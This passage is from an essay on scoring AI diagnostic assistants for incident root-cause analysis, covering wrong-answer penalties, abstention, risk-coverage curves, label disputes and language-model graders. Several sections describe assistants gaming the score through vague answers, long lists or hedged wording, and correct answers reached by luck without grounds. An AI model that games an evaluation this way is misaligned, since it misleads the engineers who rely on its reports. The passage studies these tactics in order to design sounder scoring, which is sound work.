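| "The file, 45%" | Checks the file | 11.5 |
| "The file, 45%; an attack, 35%" | Checks the file, then the attack if necessary | 21 |
| "Not established; this test would tell a bad file from an attack" | Runs the test | 22 |

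The stated probability helps only because it leads the responder to check. The shortlist helps more because it covers more of the possible causes, and the named test helps slightly more still because a single test settles both causes. A well-chosen test has a larger advantage when checks are slow. At 15 minutes per check, the shortlist saves less than a minute on average, while the single test still saves nine.

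Shortlists have a weakness that the table doesn't show. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses often followed the first one when it was wrong, perhaps because the list seemed complete. Adding "something else, 20%" might correct that impression, but only if the model assigns it enough probability, and models that give high confidence to contradictory answers don't. Probabilities also help engineers decide which cause to check first, because the best order depends on each cause's probability divided by the time it takes to check, and a ranked list without numbers doesn't include those probabilities.

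Naming a check takes more skill, because the assistant has to know what evidence would separate the remaining causes. When the fine-tuned model in the Nautil experiments left a case open, it usually failed to name a check. A named check also helps only if the engineer can run it. But the engineer can act on it without trusting a percentage, and it remains useful for a new kind of fault, where the percentage is least reliable.

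An assistant that can run the check itself should do so before replying. ARGUS has a gate that rejects a report lacking the minimum evidence for that type of alert, tells the model what kind of evidence is missing and has it search again. People are then left mostly with checks the assistant cannot run. One engineer described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a program's image, the package needed to start it, could not be downloaded. An automatic clean-up rule in the company's AWS account had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to that account, and its message did not direct the engineer there.

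## How should the evaluation of a diagnostic assistant be scored?

A company choosing between assistants can run them all on the same past incidents. In an invented example, it has 100 incidents, and in 20 of them the evidence does not determine the cause, so naming one counts as an error. Assistant A always names a cause and is right 60 times. Assistant B names a cause in 60 incidents and is right in 52 and wrong in 8. It abstains in the other 40, which include 17 of the 20 incidents where the cause can't be determined. Assistant C always abstains.

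| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| B | 52 | 8 | 40 | 52 | 44 | 28 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B score the same when 60 − 40λ = 52 − 8λ, which gives λ = 0.25. A names 40 more causes than B, of which 8 are right and 32 wrong, so choosing A adds four errors for each extra right answer. That is sensible if engineers have a quick, reliable check. At the penalty of 0.07 worked out earlier for such claims, A scores 57 and B scores 51. At the penalty of 1.5 for claims without a quick check, A scores 0, no better than C, and B scores 40. If a right answer saves 30 minutes, B's 40 points represent 20 hours saved over the 100 incidents.

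### Credit for leaving the right cases open

All 40 of B's abstentions score zero, although 17 show good judgement on undeterminable incidents and the other 23 are missed diagnoses. Another assistant with 52 right answers and 8 wrong ones would get the same scores as B even if all eight errors were on undeterminable incidents, meaning it had recognised only 12 of the 20 undeterminable incidents.

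One remedy is to treat "not established" as the right answer to an undeterminable incident and give it a full point. B's score becomes 69 − 8λ, so it beats A at every penalty, including zero. But C now scores 20 without investigating anything, and would score 50 if half of the incidents were undeterminable. The credit also raises the threshold for answering. If an assistant thinks an incident has a 20% chance of being undeterminable, abstaining earns 0.2 points on average. At λ = 1, it should then name a cause only if that cause is more than 60% likely to be right, rather than 50%. A full point is also hard to justify in minutes saved, unless abstaining ends a fruitless search or the assistant identifies which log engineers should fetch.

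The other remedy is to keep the score unchanged and report the two kinds of incident separately. B left 85% of the undeterminable incidents open and named the right cause in 65% of the solvable ones. A's figures are 0% and 75%, and C's are 100% and 0%. An assistant can't improve both figures just by changing how often it answers. Separate reporting is the better default because nobody has to decide what a correct abstention is worth.

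hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends a test set with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and passes a model only if it answers the first kind and refuses the second. A and C would both fail. Equal numbers also make the result on undeterminable incidents more precise, since with only 20 of them a single decision moves the figure by five points.

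### Why a range of penalties is better than one

A might do much better if the operator withheld its weaker answers. Suppose A states a confidence with each cause. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes the usual way to study the effect of withholding answers. The evaluator raises the confidence threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps and plots a risk–coverage curve, which shows the selective risk of the remaining answers against their coverage at each step. The table gives five invented points on A's curve.

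| Incidents answered | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| 80 | 57 | 23 | 29% | 57 | 34 | −12 | −150 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% | 50 | 40 | 20 | −40 |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% | 36 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 18 | 16 | 10 |

Each of the four penalties has its best score in a different row. With no penalty, A should answer everything, and at λ = 9 it should answer only the 20 incidents where its confidence is highest. At λ = 3, B leads by 88 points when A answers everything, but by only 4 when A is scored at its best row. Most of B's advantage therefore comes from abstaining, and a company that already owns A could get nearly the same benefit by adding a confidence threshold.

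Evaluators often reduce the curve to one number. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reports the coverage achievable at a chosen risk. This second measure suits an operator who knows what error rate a team will tolerate. If the limit is 10%, A can answer 40 incidents.

A third summary is the area under the curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets it as the average selective risk when coverage is picked at random. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that a single confident error can dominate this average. Over 100 incidents, an error in the most confident answer adds 5.2 percentage points to the area, because it also counts against every smaller set of answers. The paper proposes dividing errors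 by all cases instead of by the answers given, so the same error adds 1 point. On this measure, A's area is 11.6%, compared with 20% if its confidence were random and 8% if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

Such areas are useful for comparing methods of estimating confidence, but they average over levels of coverage that a team would never choose. Scores over a plausible range of penalties are more relevant to the team's decision. This approach has been used in medicine since 2006, where it is called decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes it as plotting benefit against preference, and recommends a test with the highest benefit across a range of preferences. The arithmetic is the same as in Chow's rule. *Decision curve analysis* explains that each false positive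 counts against the test in proportion to the odds at the doctor's threshold *t*, which are λ = *t*/(1 − *t*).

Evaluators should fix the range of thresholds before anyone sees the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but bases its interpretation on a preselected range of 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 times as much at 30%.

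### Objections to the penalty itself

Nobody knows λ exactly, but binary scoring also assumes a value for it, namely zero. The exact value matters only when plausible estimates fall on both sides of a value where the ranking changes. B beats A at every penalty between 0.5 and 3, so a team that is sure λ lies in that range doesn't need a better estimate. For the Cloudflare outage, the rough estimates ran from 0.15 to 1, depending on how long a false report of an attack would have occupied the responders. A and B cross at 0.25, which is within that range. In such a case the evaluator should publish both rankings and state the assumption that determines which one applies.

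A second worry is that a penalty makes it safe to abstain on everything. C always abstains, so it never makes an error, and it scores higher than even B once λ exceeds 6.5. Evaluations should therefore include C as a baseline in every comparison and require a minimum coverage on solvable incidents. An assistant that scores below C should not name causes at those stakes without a stricter threshold. C is still not worth buying, since a team could get the same result with no assistant.

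### Vague answers, long lists and lucky guesses

An assistant can also avoid the penalty by giving a vague answer, such as "a configuration problem in the backend", which will often be compatible with the truth. Nearly all of the root causes that *CloudIR-Bench* accepted as correct lacked important details. The evaluator should therefore fix the required level of detail in advance, preferably based on what an engineer would do with the answer.

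In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) used a five-level scale to score an assistant that investigates faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An answer gets 5 if an engineer following it would write the actual repair, and 4 if the repair would at least be in the right place. Naming the right subsystem but not the defect gets 3, and only 4 and 5 count as correct. Bi and colleagues used a simpler rule in their comparison of investigating agents. An assistant may name one running copy of a service when the recorded cause is the whole service, but naming the whole service is not enough when the recorded cause is a single copy.

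An assistant can also raise its score by listing many possible causes, because each one is another chance of being right. OpenRCA, a public collection of simulated faults, gives no credit when the number of causes named differs from the true number. That rule is too strict for a shortlist meant for engineers to check, where it makes more sense to deduct the time they spend on each wrong entry.

The scoring also needs a rule for hedged replies, so that an assistant that writes "it may be the database" can't get credit if it is right but avoid the penalty if it is wrong. A reply that names a cause and recommends a repair should count as an answer, however cautious its wording. If a reply only proposes something to check, it should get the much smaller penalty for a wasted check.

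Penalizing wrong answers does not detect answers that are right by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites two studies of this problem. OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to OpenRCA, found that a large share of correct identifications had no proper grounds. A study of agents that repair software found that between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached the repair through a chaotic or unverified process. To detect lucky answers, an evaluator can require evidence for each claim, or remove the decisive evidence and check whether the assistant still names the cause, as the researchers did with Nautil.

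### When engineers disagree about the cause

An incident may have several causes. The Cloudflare outage required both the permissions change and software that crashed on an oversized file, so an assistant that named either one would have been partly right. People can therefore disagree about whether an answer is wrong, and research on root-cause labels shows that the disagreement can be large.

Two Volvo engineers judged the truck assistant's three leading hypotheses for each of 12 incidents, using the same written scale and knowing the actual repair. The first accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, and the second in four. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They differed mainly in strictness, since the second engineer accepted nothing that the first rejected. If an incident counts as right when an engineer accepted any of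 the three hypotheses, the assistant scores 6 with the first engineer and −4 with the second at λ = 1, so the choice of engineer matters as much here as the choice of penalty.

People agree much better on broad categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort 156 incidents into four categories, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. When the researchers labelled 31 of them again, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.89. But an engineer cannot work out what to repair from the label "operational failure", so a test scored on such categories would reward the vague answers that an evaluator wants to discourage.

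Public test cases can also have flaws. Bi and colleagues checked 542 before choosing which to use, and only 348 passed. Among the rejected cases, 8 had contradictory labels, 20 contained several faults and 14 lacked the faulty component or its data.

Evaluators can reduce these disputes by having engineers list every acceptable cause before they see the assistant's answers. Where two engineers still disagree, the evaluator can calculate the score under both opinions. If a strict engineer rejects a quarter of the right answers from both A and B, A has 45 right and 55 wrong, and B has 39 right and 21 wrong. Their scores are then equal at λ = 0.18 instead of 0.25, and B still scores higher at any larger penalty. But at λ = 3, B's score falls from 28 to −24, below C's. Disputed labels may therefore change whether an assistant is good enough to use without changing how it ranks against another.

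### Labels written with hindsight

A written incident review draws on evidence responders did not have. An assistant that said "not established" at noon on 18 November could have been right, even though Cloudflare published the cause later. Scoring that answer against the published cause would count a sound abstention as a missed diagnosis. Public reports also record only what a company chooses to disclose, as *CloudIR-Bench* acknowledges.

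Knowing the answer makes evidence look more conclusive than it was. To separate faulty reasoning from missing evidence, Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave a model the true cause of faults it had misdiagnosed and asked it to find a chain of evidence leading there. They warn that their count of cases with missing evidence is a minimum, because a model that knows the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not have singled out. Two engineers who also knew the answers classified a sample of these failures, and their agreement was 0.625, so deciding which incidents are undeterminable is itself uncertain.

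The remedy is to freeze the evidence at the moment of the question. Seegers and colleagues gave their assistant the software as it stood just before the repair and withheld all later records. An engineer who has not read the review can then judge whether the frozen evidence determines the cause. Suppose 10 of the 23 incidents that B left open and that were counted as solvable were in fact undeterminable at that moment. B would then have left open 27 of 30 undeterminable incidents and missed 13 diagnoses instead of 23, but its penalised score would not change.

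### Language models as graders

Reading hundreds of free-text diagnoses is slow, so evaluators often use a language model to grade them. Such graders can be too generous or too strict. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. The grading model gave the chatbot's answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24, and agreement between the two was only 0.14. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covered legal questions, the grading model was too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because the answers left something out, and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected.

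A penalty magnifies the effect of this kind of strictness. A grader with the error rates from *Beyond Case Law* would mark about 44 of B's answers right and 16 wrong. B's score at λ = 3 would fall from 28 to about −2, although its answers had not changed.

Graders may also score cautious assistants unfairly, as reward models do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested were biased against answers that expressed doubt, even when the doubt did not affect whether the answer was correct.

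Specific questions seem to help graders agree. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), graders checked software specifications against itemised criteria. A language model agreed with a person on 89.9% of the items, and two people agreed on 89.6%. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that models and people agreed closely on whether an explanation of a software failure gave the cause and a useful action, but less on whether it was brief. That study covered only 24 explanations.

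The results were less reassuring on the truck incidents, which are a harder test. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a hypothesis in nine incidents, the same nine as the more lenient engineer, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in five. Sonnet had also written the hypotheses, so it may have favoured its own work. An evaluator should use a grader from a different model family and have engineers regrade a sample. When λ is high, the engineers should pay most attention to answers that the grader marked wrong.

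### A procedure

1. Set λ from costs. For each kind of claim, estimate the minutes lost to a wrong cause and saved by a right one, and fix a low and a high value before running the test.

2. Include undeterminable incidents, drawn from the same teams and systems as the rest so that an assistant can't recognise them by their source. One supply is the kind of case that Bi and colleagues left out of their comparison for lack of evidence, of which they found 56.

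3. Write down what counts as an answer, an abstention and a failed run. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, found diagnostic programs that had crashed internally but still returned a complete list of suspects, which was just their input in its original order. A crash belongs in a separate column, because it shows nothing about the assistant's judgement.

4. Report coverage beside selective risk, both overall and for each system, with the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then apply their own λ. Hu and colleagues compared published methods across several systems. When one method's average lead was larger than the variation in that lead between systems, it held on every system in 14 of 15 comparisons. When it was smaller, the lead reversed on at least one system in 6 of 8.

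5. Recheck after each round of tuning, on incidents that the developers did not use. Small changes can have large effects. Gopal and Krishnan deleted one instruction, to prefer the anomaly that began first, and the number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. Chance also has large effects, so the evaluator should repeat the runs. Three runs of one agent in Bi and colleagues' comparison were right in 62%, 69% and 76% of the same cases. The choice of incidents adds further uncertainty. With 100 incidents, it could move B's score of 28 at λ = 3 by about 21 points in either direction, so a developer who sees a gain of ten points after tuning needs more incidents before crediting the change.
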